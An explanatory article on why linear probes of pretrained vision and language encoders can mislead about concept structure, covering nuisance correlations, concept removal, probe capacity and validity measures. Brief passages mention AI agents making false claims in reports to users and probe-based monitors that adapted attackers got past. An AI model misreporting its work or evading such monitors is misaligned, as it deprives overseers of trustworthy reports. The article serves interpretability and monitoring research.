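# Why probing pretrained models can mislead about concept structure

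## What a probe measures and what a pretrained encoder contains

Probing tests what information a trained neural network carries about its inputs. A researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records the numbers one of its layers produces, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from those numbers alone. If the classifier does well on inputs it was not trained on, the numbers contain information about the label. A good score does not show that the network organises its inputs by that label or that its behaviour depends on it, though readers, and quite often authors, draw these conclusions.

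*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) uses dSprites, a collection of computer-drawn pictures that each contain one shape. The pictures vary in six properties: shape (square, ellipse or heart), size, colour, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. Researchers like such collections because they know every property of every picture.

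The encoder is the pretrained network with its weights frozen. It turns each picture into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. DINOv3-B/16, a vision model that Meta trained on unlabeled images, produces 768 numbers per picture. An embedding can come from the encoder's output or from an inner layer. A language model produces one at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word).

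Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the embeddings carry size, the target concept. Colour, position and shape are then nuisances, which are properties the embeddings also carry but the study is not about, whether or not they correlate with size in the data. A linear probe multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts "large" if the total is above zero. The weights define a direction in the space of embeddings, and the total depends only on how far along that direction an embedding lies. For a concept with more than two values, such as shape, the probe computes one total per value and picks the highest. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a powerful one could learn to compute the concept from almost any embedding that preserves the picture.

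### Reading the score

Decodability is how well the probe predicts the target concept on held-out data, meaning pictures not used to train it. If the measure is accuracy, the share of held-out pictures the probe gets right, it should first be compared with what guessing would achieve, which is 50% for size if half the shapes are large and 33% for shape if three shapes are equally common. Even with that comparison, the score is hard to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a score of 87.8 and asks whether it is high or low. The answer depends on what the same probe would score using simpler features or a network that had learned nothing.

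AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen large shape gets a higher total than a randomly chosen small one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Computing it doesn't require a cut-off, but acting on the probe does, and a probe with a high AUROC can still detect poorly at the cut-off someone needs. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained probes to spot false claims in the reports that AI agents give their users. On 332 real runs, of which an AI judge had marked 37 as containing such a claim, the AUROC was 0.979. The probe caught 21 of the 37 when the cut-off was set so that 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, and seven when it was set for 1%. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so even the 1% rate could mean false alarms in a fair number of honest runs.

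For a concept that varies continuously, such as horizontal position, the usual measure is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. An R² of 0 means the probe does no better than that guess, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The same formula can also measure how well the concepts predict the embedding, and the two values can differ greatly.

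### Where probing came from and who uses it now

Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers to the layers of image networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers, which take a reading without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error on held-out photographs fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they report. The same paper contains an early warning that random weights can make a label easier to read off. In a small network for handwritten digits, the layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training.

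In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) studied the probe's direction itself. To get a direction for "striped", they collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, train a linear classifier to tell their embeddings apart, and take the vector perpendicular to the boundary, which they call a concept activation vector. They then measure whether a small step along the vector raises the network's score for "zebra". Even a meaningless set of pictures yields such a vector, so they typically repeat the training 500 times against fresh random pictures and keep only concepts whose effect is consistent.

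Probing for linguistic properties flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a long catalogue of what network layers contain, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). By 2026 probes also had practical uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google runs them in user-facing versions of its language model Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because the model computes its embeddings anyway, so the only extra expense is the probe itself. A probe that passed its uncertain cases to a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the price. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and attackers who adapted to the defence still got through.

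Other researchers probe for truthfulness or deception, and the model they probe may not be the one that wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts from Gemini agents through the openly available GLM-4.7-Flash and probed GLM's embeddings. Their probe may well be useful for flagging false reports, but it cannot measure anything inside the agent that wrote them. This hardly matters for a monitor as long as it flags the right reports, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what a model knows or intends.

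### Why an embedding holds more than the concept

The makers of a general-purpose encoder do not know what later users will want from it. One user needs the colour of the shape and another needs its position, so an embedding that dropped either would be worse for somebody. The same applies to a model that answers questions, since the next question may be about anything.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, show that a model's inner layers can keep far more information than its task requires. They gave vision-language models computer-drawn scenes of three to ten objects and asked a yes-or-no question about each scene, such as whether it contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes on the models' inner layers. At the best layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes identified the colour of the object in question with 85% accuracy, where chance is 12%,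 and its size with 89%, where chance is 50%. Some questions mentioned colour or size, so these figures partly reflect information the model needed to answer. No question mentioned the other objects, but a probe could still estimate how many there were with an average error of 0.6, against 2.0 for the baseline. The questions also never mentioned the object's position, yet a probe placed it in the right cell of a three-by-three grid 37% of the time, against 11% by chance. When the colour probe had only the model's output scores for "yes" and "no", its accuracy was 14%.

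An embedding of one of the drawn shapes will contain information about its size, colour, position and outline, and about properties that nobody thought to label. A probe trained to predict size receives all of this information, and training will use any of it that lowers the error.

### Four things a good score might mean

The claim that a model "represents size" may mean any of four things. The weakest is that a probe can decode size from the embedding. Held-out accuracy well above a sensible baseline directly supports this for the encoder, layer and pictures in the study.

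The claim that an encoder contains size may also mean that the probe's score tracks size itself and not a correlate. Testing on held-out pictures can't establish this if they come from the same collection as the training pictures, because any correlation in one will be in the other. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a vector built from pictures of CEOs, and the top three showed pinstripes. The vector had apparently picked up suits and ties. A "CEO" classifier built this way could score very well on pictures of executives by detecting their clothes.

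A stronger reading is that size organises the representation, meaning that it is one of the main ways in which embeddings differ from each other. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) compared decoding with organisation, using drawn scenes of four people and two animals, whose positions take twelve numbers to describe. Linear probes on DINOv3 embeddings recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88, but the twelve numbers explained only 0.18 of the variance of the embeddings. That is well above the 0.02 for an untrained network of the same design, and about a third of the most that any twelve quantities could have explained. Position is therefore a nontrivial part of the embedding, but most of the variation between embeddings comes from something else.

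They may also mean that the model uses size when it produces its output. Probe accuracy alone does not show this, because the researcher added the probe and the network may never use the direction that the probe reads. The evidence has to come from changing the embedding and observing the output. Organisation and use do not imply each other either. For example, later layers can put large weights on a direction with very little variance.

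Inferring how a network organises concepts from what a probe can decode usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that a network represents concepts as directions in its embedding space, so that changing an object from small to large moves the embedding in the same direction whatever else is in the picture. The strong version covers every concept the network uses, while the weak version covers only some.

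The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is false as stated. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a network stores features linearly from the claim that a linear readout can access them. The hypothesis combines these claims, but a probe tests only the second.

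Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, illustrate the gap with cubes and spheres. The step from small to large may point one way for all cubes and another way for all spheres, even when a single boundary separates large from small. They looked for such differences in 46 vision encoders, using the step from two to three in pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. The step's direction was more consistent than chance in every case within one kind of picture, and in 47% of cases between kinds.

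### How the extra information misleads

Other information in an embedding can confound measures of how it represents a concept, raising or lowering them. Information that correlates with the concept can raise probe accuracy, while unrelated information can lower a variance-based measure of linear structure.

To see how a probe's score can be misleadingly high, suppose that nine out of ten large shapes are red, nine out of ten small ones are blue, and the two sizes are equally common. A probe for size that picks up colour and ignores size scores 90% on held-out pictures of this kind. It scores 50% on pictures where colour and size are independent, and 10% where the pairing is reversed. The original 90% score isn't enough to detect this reliance on colour. Detecting it requires recolouring the shapes while keeping their size, then measuring how much the score changes, which is the probe's nuisance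 sensitivity.

A common test of linear structure can understate it even when the data contain no correlations. The test assigns one vector to each concept value ("red", "large", "square"), adds up the vectors that apply to a picture, and measures what share of the variance in the embeddings these sums explain. Suppose the labelled concepts combine by exact addition and contribute one unit of variance. Now put the shapes on textured backgrounds that are independent of every concept and contribute four units in other directions. The sums explain 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance. Every concept is still perfectly decodable and additive, but a researcher who looked only at the 20% would report that the encoder has little linear structure. Uselis and colleagues therefore use projected R², which keeps only the part of each embedding that lies in the directions their probes use, and rescales it,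 before computing the share.

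## How extra information gets into a probe

A probe trained to detect size can also weight colour for several reasons, and no single remedy fixes them all. The simplest reason is that colour and size are correlated in the training pictures.

### When the nuisance usually agrees with the concept

Two numbers can describe each of the red and blue shapes from earlier. The target concept T is +1 for a large shape and −1 for a small one, and the nuisance N is +1 for red and −1 for blue. An idealised encoder puts T on one axis of the embedding and N on the other, without noise. Large and small shapes are equally common, and T and N agree in 90% of the training pictures.

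Among the large shapes, N averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The average embedding of a large shape is therefore (1, 0.8), and the average for a small shape is (−1, −0.8). A simple linear probe uses the difference between these two averages as its weights. The difference is (2, 1.6), so its score is 2T + 1.6N.

| Shape | T | N | Share of training pictures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | +1 | +1 | 45% | 3.6 |
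| Large blue | +1 | −1 | 5% | 0.4 |
| Small red | −1 | +1 | 5% | −0.4 |
| Small blue | −1 | −1 | 45% | −3.6 |

Every large shape scores above every small one, so accuracy is 100% and AUROC is 1, and both stay the same for any other mix of the four kinds. Yet changing a shape's colour moves its score by 3.2, compared with 4 for changing its size. If T and N agreed in only half the pictures, N would average zero among both large and small shapes. The difference would then be (2, 0), and colour would not affect the score.

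Real embeddings are noisy, and with noise, a probe's weight on colour affects its accuracy. Suppose we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both axes. A probe that uses only the T axis gets 84% of pictures right, whatever their colours. The probe with weights (2, 1.6) gets 88% on pictures like the training ones, 74% where colour and size are independent, and 60% where their pairing is reversed. A researcher who compared the two probes on held-out pictures from the original collection would choose the second, even though it is the worse detector of size.

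The method used to fit the probe also affects how much weight it gives N. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) note in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that, on the same four noiseless points, a max-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training case, gives N no weight. Least-squares regression also gives N no weight, because T alone fits the labels exactly. Logistic regression, a common choice for probes, approaches this solution very slowly. Its first step from zero weights is exactly in the direction (2, 1.6). The weight on N then levels off near 1.1 while the weight on T keeps growing slowly, and plain gradient descent with a step size of 1 needs roughly 100,000 steps before N's weight is a tenth of T's. Stopping early or putting a heavy penalty on large weights keeps the probe close to the class-mean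 version.

### Why a probe uses features it does not need

It would be reassuring if a clean enough concept signal kept the nuisance out, at least in a fully trained probe. Kumar, Tan and Sharma, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), prove that it need not. Their theorem starts from conditions that favour the probe:

- The encoder is frozen, and the concept and the nuisance occupy separate coordinates of an embedding centred on zero.
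- The concept's own coordinates separate the training labels perfectly with a linear boundary, so the nuisance cannot add any accuracy.
- Training maximises the margin. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it runs for ever.

The last assumption, about correlation, only has to hold for the margin points, which are the training cases nearest the boundary of the best probe that uses only the concept's coordinates. Among these few cases, the nuisance coordinates must also separate the labels linearly. If they do, the max-margin probe on the whole embedding gives the nuisance a nonzero weight. Kumar and colleagues show that this condition is also necessary when the concept occupies a single coordinate. The four shapes in the table do not meet the condition because all four are margin points and colour does not separate large from small among them.

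The theorem applies after a small change to the example. Suppose the shapes whose colour and size disagree are easier to judge, so that their size reading is ±2 instead of ±1. The cases nearest the boundary are now large red at (1, 1) and small blue at (−1, −1), and colour separates those two. A probe that reads size alone leaves them at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Giving size twice the weight of colour raises the distance to 1.34, the most any linear probe can achieve. Both probes classify every picture correctly, but max-margin training selects the one that responds to colour.

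The proof rotates the clean probe's weight vector by a small angle θ towards a nuisance direction that separates the margin points. The concept's contribution to the margin is multiplied by cos θ, a fractional loss of about θ²/2, while the nuisance adds an amount proportional to sin θ, or about θ. For a small enough angle, the gain exceeds the loss at every margin point, and points further from the boundary stay beyond the original margin. The clean probe therefore can't have the largest margin.

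The margin points won't always line up like this, but a strong correlation makes it more likely. If nine pictures in ten pair large with red or small with blue, most of the margin points will probably be among them. Nagarajan and colleagues call the resulting imbalance a geometric skew, and treat the slow convergence of gradient descent as a separate, statistical skew. They tested a max-margin classifier on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They passed the digits through a fixed random transformation with enough dimensions to make the classes separable, and added one coordinate to represent background colour. As the correlation between colour and class in training rose from none to complete, accuracy on digits with the colours reversed fell steadily.

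The theorem does not give the size of the unwanted weight, so experiments are needed to show how much it matters in practice. Kumar and colleagues ran theirs with ordinary cross-entropy training, mostly on real text. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task was to say whether the second sentence contradicts the first. The probe was trained to detect negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which are common in contradictions. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa only on pairs without such words, so encoding negation did not help with the task. When the contradiction and negation labels agreed in half of the probing data, the probe scored about 50%, which is chance. Its accuracy rose as the two labels agreed more often. Anyone who had only the correlated data would have reported that the model represents negation.

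This is good evidence that a probe can report an absent concept, but the setting was harsh because fine-tuning had made contradiction prominent in the embeddings and the concept had little or no signal of its own. In a general-purpose encoder the concept may be much easier to read, so the probe should put less weight on the nuisance, though the theorem gives no reason to expect that weight to be zero.

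### What this does to concept removal

Some researchers use probes to delete a concept from embeddings, for example to stop a classifier from using an author's gender. Iterative nullspace projection (Ravfogel et al., 2020) trains a linear probe, removes the probe's direction from every embedding, and repeats until no linear probe can predict the concept. If the probe's direction is tilted toward a nuisance feature, the procedure damages that feature and leaves part of the concept behind.

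For the red and blue shapes, removing the direction (2, 1.6) leaves only a multiple of 1.6T − 2N in each embedding. Large and small shapes now have the same average, so a retrained linear probe can't detect size. But the multiple is different for each of the four kinds of shape, so a nonlinear classifier could still recover size perfectly. The removal also makes the colour reading depend on size. A classifier that reads the colour axis used to receive 1 for every red shape, but now receives 0.12 for a large one and 1.10 for a small one.

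This one-step version is an existing method called Mean Projection, which *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) lists among the standard techniques. According to that paper, earlier attempts to keep more of the useful information gave up the guarantee that no linear classifier can predict the concept. The paper's goal is to keep both the information and the guarantee. Some distortion is unavoidable while the data stay correlated. In the two-axis example, the only linear readings with equal averages for large and small shapes are multiples of 1.6T − 2N, and none of them is colour alone.

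To test removal, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that did not use the concept, so correct removal should not have harmed them. On MultiNLI, iterative nullspace projection reduced the contradiction classifier to chance accuracy at every nonzero level of correlation between the concept and the task. On two collections of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% under the same conditions. Ravfogel's advice to stop when main-task performance starts to drop did not solve the problem. In a test on artificial sentences, the task was to spot number words, the concept was sentence length, and the two agreed 80% of the time. At the stopping point, the classifier depended more on length than it had at the start. Changing only the length moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

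An alternative is adversarial removal, which trains the embedding so that a probe for the concept fails. On MultiNLI, the accuracy of the probe for negation stopped falling at a level that depended on how often the negation and contradiction labels agreed. The probe's accuracy would level off this way whether negation had been removed and the probe was predicting it from contradiction, or some information about negation remained. Further tests showed that the classifier was still using negation.

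Researchers also remove concepts to find out what a model uses. In amnesic probing, they take a drop in task accuracy after the removal as evidence that the model relied on the concept. But Kumar and colleagues got such drops from classifiers that had never relied on the concept.

### More dimensions than training pictures

A probe can also fit its training labels perfectly when they have nothing to do with the pictures. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counts how many ways of dividing a set of points into two classes a linear boundary can reproduce. The points must be in general position, which rules out accidental alignments such as three points on one line in a plane. For p points in d dimensions, and a boundary that need not pass through the origin, the number is

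2 × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that reproduces the existing labels can pass through the new point, shifting it slightly can put that point in either class, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can have only one label. Forcing the boundary through the new point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that double equals the count for the existing points in one fewer dimension.

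For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. With the four coloured shapes, the two that fail are those that group large red with small blue and give the other pair the opposite label. For 100 points in 99 dimensions, the sum includes every term from C(99, 0) to C(99, 99), which add up to 2⁹⁹. Doubling this gives 2¹⁰⁰, which is every possible labelling, and adding dimensions doesn't change this. So a researcher could label 100 pictures by tossing a coin and still find a linear probe that fits them all.

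A linear boundary on the 768 numbers that DINOv3-B/16 produces can fit any labelling of up to 769 pictures in general position. With 1,538 pictures, two for each weight including the constant, it can fit exactly half of all labellings. Cover calls this ratio of two the natural capacity of a linear boundary. The share falls sharply above that ratio. With 100 weights and 300 pictures, a linear boundary can fit only a few labellings in a billion.

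Held-out testing exposes this kind of memorisation. A probe that has fitted labels assigned by coin toss scores about 50% on new pictures, however well it did in training. The test examples must be independent of the training examples, because with near-copies, frames from the same video or tokens from the same document, memorised labels can raise the test score. The researcher must also choose the layer and the probe's settings using data outside the test set. With 100 held-out pictures, a useless probe's score has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points around 50%, and the best of 48 such probes would average about 61% if their errors were independent.

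Small training sets also leave the boundary undetermined. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training labels would put it in different classes. With 100 randomly labelled points in 99 dimensions, almost every new point is ambiguous, so its class depends on which perfect fit the training procedure finds. Even with ten training points per dimension, his formula implies that about one new point in nine is ambiguous when the number of dimensions is large. Cover notes that the formula doesn't account for the tendency of real categories to cluster. Pretrained embeddings often cluster a good deal, which is presumably why probes can generalise from far fewer examples than the formula suggests.

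Held-out testing can't reveal a correlation that the training and held-out pictures share. A high held-out score also doesn't show that the probe's weight vector matches the direction in which the encoder represents size.

### Weights that only cancel noise

The difference between decoding a signal and locating it caused trouble in brain research before it did in neural network research. Neuroscientists train linear classifiers on recordings from many channels, such as electrodes on the scalp, and often take a large weight to mean that the channel carries the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show that this inference can fail badly, and give the hypothetical example of a surgeon who relies on a map of the weights and cuts the wrong tissue.

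Their simplest example has two channels. The first records a signal plus a disturbance, s + d, and the second records only d. For the drawn shapes, s could be size (+1 or −1) and d the brightness of the background. If brightness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, a probe that reads the first channel alone identifies size only 63% of the time. Subtracting the second channel from the first gives s exactly. The best probe therefore has weights (1, −1) and makes no mistakes, even though half of its weight is on a channel that contains no information about size.

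A change in size moves the embedding along (1, 0), which Haufe and colleagues call the activation pattern. The probe's weights, which they call an extraction filter, lie at 45° to it because the filter has to both pick up the signal and suppress everything else. In another of their examples, the classes differ only in the first channel, but correlated noise makes the optimal weights proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative second channel gets twice the weight of the first. The best classifier's output correlates at 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

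A probe can put a large weight on a channel that carries only a nuisance without its score depending on that nuisance. In the brightness example, a brighter background raises both channels equally, and the second weight cancels the change, so the score stays the same. Setting that weight to zero would make the score depend heavily on brightness. Inspecting the weights is therefore no substitute for changing the nuisance in the input and measuring how the score responds.

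For a single linear probe, Haufe and colleagues recover the pattern by multiplying the covariance matrix of the embeddings by the weight vector. The result is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the probe's score. In the example, the matrix has rows (10, 9) and (9, 9), and multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives the correct pattern, (1, 0). The weights and the pattern are guaranteed to point the same way only if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rarely true of embeddings.

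Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, apply the point to concept activation vectors, which are usually classifier weights. They made pairs of pictures with and without a known concept, such as a timestamp pasted onto a photograph of a skin lesion, and took the shift between the two embeddings as the true direction. They compared it with the weights of a linear classifier and with a pattern vector, which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference between the class means. The pattern was closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, on each of three datasets, but the classifier weights separated the pictures better. The weights are therefore better for detecting a concept, though there is reason to prefer the pattern for describing its direction or moving an embedding along it.

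Patterns don't correct for correlation, however, and can make its effects worse. In the noiseless example with T and N, least squares finds the clean weights (1, 0), but converting them to a pattern gives (1, 0.8), which is the contaminated difference of class means, rescaled. The pattern shows whatever tends to accompany the concept in the data, and in this example colour accompanies size. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) therefore starts from pattern vectors and then tries to separate correlated concepts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) instead recommends changing the sample, by drawing all the examples for a concept vector from a single class so that the class cannot vary with the concept.

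## Separating the concept from its correlates in the data

To find out whether a probe detects size or colour, a researcher needs pictures in which size and colour vary independently, and usually has to select or make them. It is best to do this before training anything, because balanced data can prevent a probe from relying on a nuisance variable as well as reveal when it does.

### Building the dataset

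Separating a concept from its correlates starts with listing the properties that could let a probe predict the concept without detecting it. In photographs these are often the background, the camera and the website the pictures came from. In text they include length, topic, author and particular words. Some correlates follow from the concept itself. For example, a large white shape on a black background makes the whole picture brighter than a small one does, so a probe for size could rely on brightness unless some of the large shapes are dimmer.

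It takes little effort to check how well a nuisance variable predicts the concept on its own. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, checked how well brain size predicts gender, because they were training classifiers to predict gender from brain scans. Brain size alone gave an F1 score of about 0.8, where chance is 0.5. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A classifier trained on the scans could have reached the same score from brain size alone.

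The researcher then crosses the nuisance with the concept and counts the cases in each cell. If size and colour agree in 90% of 1,000 pictures, the cells hold 450 large red, 50 large blue, 50 small red and 450 small blue shapes. Keeping 50 from each cell balances the data but throws away 800 pictures. For testing, scoring every picture and giving the four cells equal weight wastes less data. The resulting accuracy estimate is about as precise as one from 360 balanced pictures, because the two small cells limit its precision. Collecting more large blue and small red shapes would help more than any reweighting.

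Each two-valued nuisance doubles the number of cells, so size and five such nuisances make 64, and in a natural collection many will be empty. Balancing each nuisance separately is easier, but it can miss combinations that predict the concept. Suppose large shapes are red on the left and blue on the right, while small shapes are blue on the left and red on the right. Neither colour nor side alone predicts size, but together they predict it perfectly.

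Cases with a common origin, such as several edits of one review, belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. In language data, even a repeated word can spoil the test. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe receives the embeddings of one or two words or phrases and predicts a grammatical or semantic label. In one large part-of-speech dataset, looking up the same item in the training data was enough to answer 98% of the test, compared with 3% in a dataset about relations between nouns.

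Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the test items that a lookup could answer. On the part-of-speech data, this lowered the accuracy of a probe with one hidden layer from about 97% to 83% with the language model BERT, and from about 80% to 28% with an untrained copy of BERT, which has random weights. The untrained copy's original score had come largely from words the probe had memorised. Removing words that always have the same label probably also left harder items, which may explain much of the trained model's smaller drop. Accuracy fell more with the untrained copy in 11 of the 17 datasets, and most of the exceptions had few repeated items to remove.

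A stricter test holds out a whole value of the nuisance variable. For example, a probe for size is trained on red and blue shapes, with size balanced across the two colours, and then tested on green ones. Holding out a combination of values gives results that are harder to interpret. If the training data contain no large blue shapes, every blue shape in them is small, so the omission itself creates a correlation between colour and size. Recognising large blue shapes as large is then a demanding test, and a probe may fail it only because it learned that correlation.

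The last step is to edit inputs so that only the nuisance changes, for instance by recolouring a shape. The original and edited pictures then differ only in what the edit changed, whereas pictures from different balanced cells may also differ in ways nobody has listed.

### Probes that never saw the concept

Collections of photographs rarely show an everyday object equally often with and without its correlates. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke show how well a probe can do on such photographs without learning the object. They trained probes on an inner layer of ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, including cars, horses and buildings, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it for each probe. They then ran each probe on more pictures without the object until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them. Finally, they trained a new probe to tell these false positives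 from other pictures without the object, so the training data for the new "horse" probe contained no horses.

The false-positive probes averaged 74% accuracy on held-out pictures with and without the object, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The weight vectors of the two probes for the same object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", objects that tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

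Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from spurious correlations. Their experiment suggests this, but it can't establish how much of the accuracy comes from them. A picture that the horse probe wrongly flags may show an empty pasture, but it may also show a cow, which shares legs, a coat and a body shape with a horse. A probe trained on cows could detect horses by features that horses really have. Choosing pictures by the ordinary probe's score also pulls the new probe towards the ordinary probe's direction, even if that direction is a good one and the errors are noise. The 74% result does show that a probe can score well on a concept without being trained on a single example of it.

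Swapping the backgrounds is a more direct test. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept the objects in the test pictures and replaced everything around them with random pictures that did not contain the object. They compared several probe designs, with chance at 50%:

| Probe | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Logistic regression, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% |
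| Difference of class means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Difference of class means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% |
| Logistic regression and segmentation averaged, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% |

An inner layer of ResNet-50 has a grid of positions, with the same channels at each. The ordinary probes have a separate weight for every channel at every position, while the pooled probes first sum each channel over the grid. Pooling helped a little in every design. It also made the probes for "building" rely less on the upper corners of the picture, which they had presumably used because those corners show whether there is sky.

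A segmentation probe learns to mark the grid positions an object occupies, using outlines drawn in advance. It lost the least accuracy when the backgrounds changed but was the least accurate on ordinary pictures. It also tended to pick up textures. For cars, it responded to shiny metal, whereas logistic regression responded to wheels, roads and vegetation. Averaging the two kinds of pooled probe kept the accuracy of logistic regression on ordinary pictures and a little under half of the segmentation probe's advantage on pictures with swapped backgrounds.

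The difference of class means did worst on swapped backgrounds, although Pahde and colleagues had found it closer to a concept's true direction. It was also the only one of the three basic designs that did not improve with more training data. If 99 of 100 car pictures contain a road, the one picture of a car in a showroom barely changes the average, but logistic regression can shift its boundary to fit that picture.

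All of these probes did badly on the swapped pictures, though the test may exaggerate their reliance on scenery. A horse pasted into a kitchen looks unlike any photograph the probe trained on, and the new surroundings may change how the network encodes the horse. Pasting the horse into a different pasture would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the pasting itself.

### Four measures of what a score tracks

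These probes lack what psychologists call discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959 that a test of anxiety, for example, should agree with other tests of anxiety (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from tests of something else, such as depression (discriminant validity). Scores on the two tests may well correlate, since anxious people are often depressed. But among people who are equally anxious, the anxiety score should not depend on depression.

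Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, applies this requirement to probes on language models. The target T and the nuisance N each have two values, and Klein compares four measures of a probe's score s:

- Decodability is the AUROC for T on test data in which T and N are as strongly correlated as in training.
- Leakage is how well the score separates the values of N when T is fixed: ½ × Σₜ |AUROC(s → N given T = t) − 0.5|. It runs from 0 to 0.5.
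- Conflict is the AUROC for T on only those cases where T and N disagree, such as large blue and small red shapes.
- Edit sensitivity is the average change in score when an edit flips only N, divided by the average gap in score between the two values of T in balanced data. At 0 the edits cause no net shift, and at 1 they move the score as far as a change of T would. The sign is positive if the score moves towards the value of T that usually accompanies the new value of N.

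Edit sensitivity measures nuisance sensitivity. Klein also reports the average absolute change, because positive and negative changes can cancel in an ordinary average.

The measures are easy to work out for the two noisy probes from the earlier example, where size and colour agreed in 90% of the pictures. One probe uses only the size axis, and the other has weights of 2 on size and 1.6 on colour.

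| Measure | Size-only probe | Probe with weights (2, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Leakage | 0 | 0.31 |
| Conflict | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Edit sensitivity | 0 | 0.80 |

The contaminated probe looks better on decodability, but the other three measures show the contamination. Leakage and conflict require only nuisance labels, whereas edit sensitivity requires edited inputs. Conflict is not sufficient by itself, because a probe that classified every blue shape as large and every red one as small, the reverse of the usual colour pattern, would score a perfect 1. It is useful as a further test of probes that already decode the concept well.

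### Equally accurate probes that respond differently

Klein tested four pairs of target and nuisance:

| Text | Target | Nuisance | Edits | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 210 | 41% |
| Short biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation words | 1,427 | 58% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 1,083 | 68% |

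People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews. The language model gpt-oss-120b made the others, for instance by changing a subject's first name and pronouns, or by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Two judges, gpt-oss-120b and a version of Qwen, then compared each original with its edit. Klein did not tell them which text was the edit or what should have changed. An edit counted only if both judges found that it changed the nuisance but not the target, made no other major change to the meaning, and was as fluent as the original. For the Amazon reviews, Klein used a word list to check the nuisance instead, and the judges also had to find the opinion equally strong.

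Any edit may move a score a little, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and should affect neither the target nor the nuisance. These edits produced a median shift of between 0.01 and 0.06. A nuisance edit counts as evidence of sensitivity only if it moves the score by clearly more than that.

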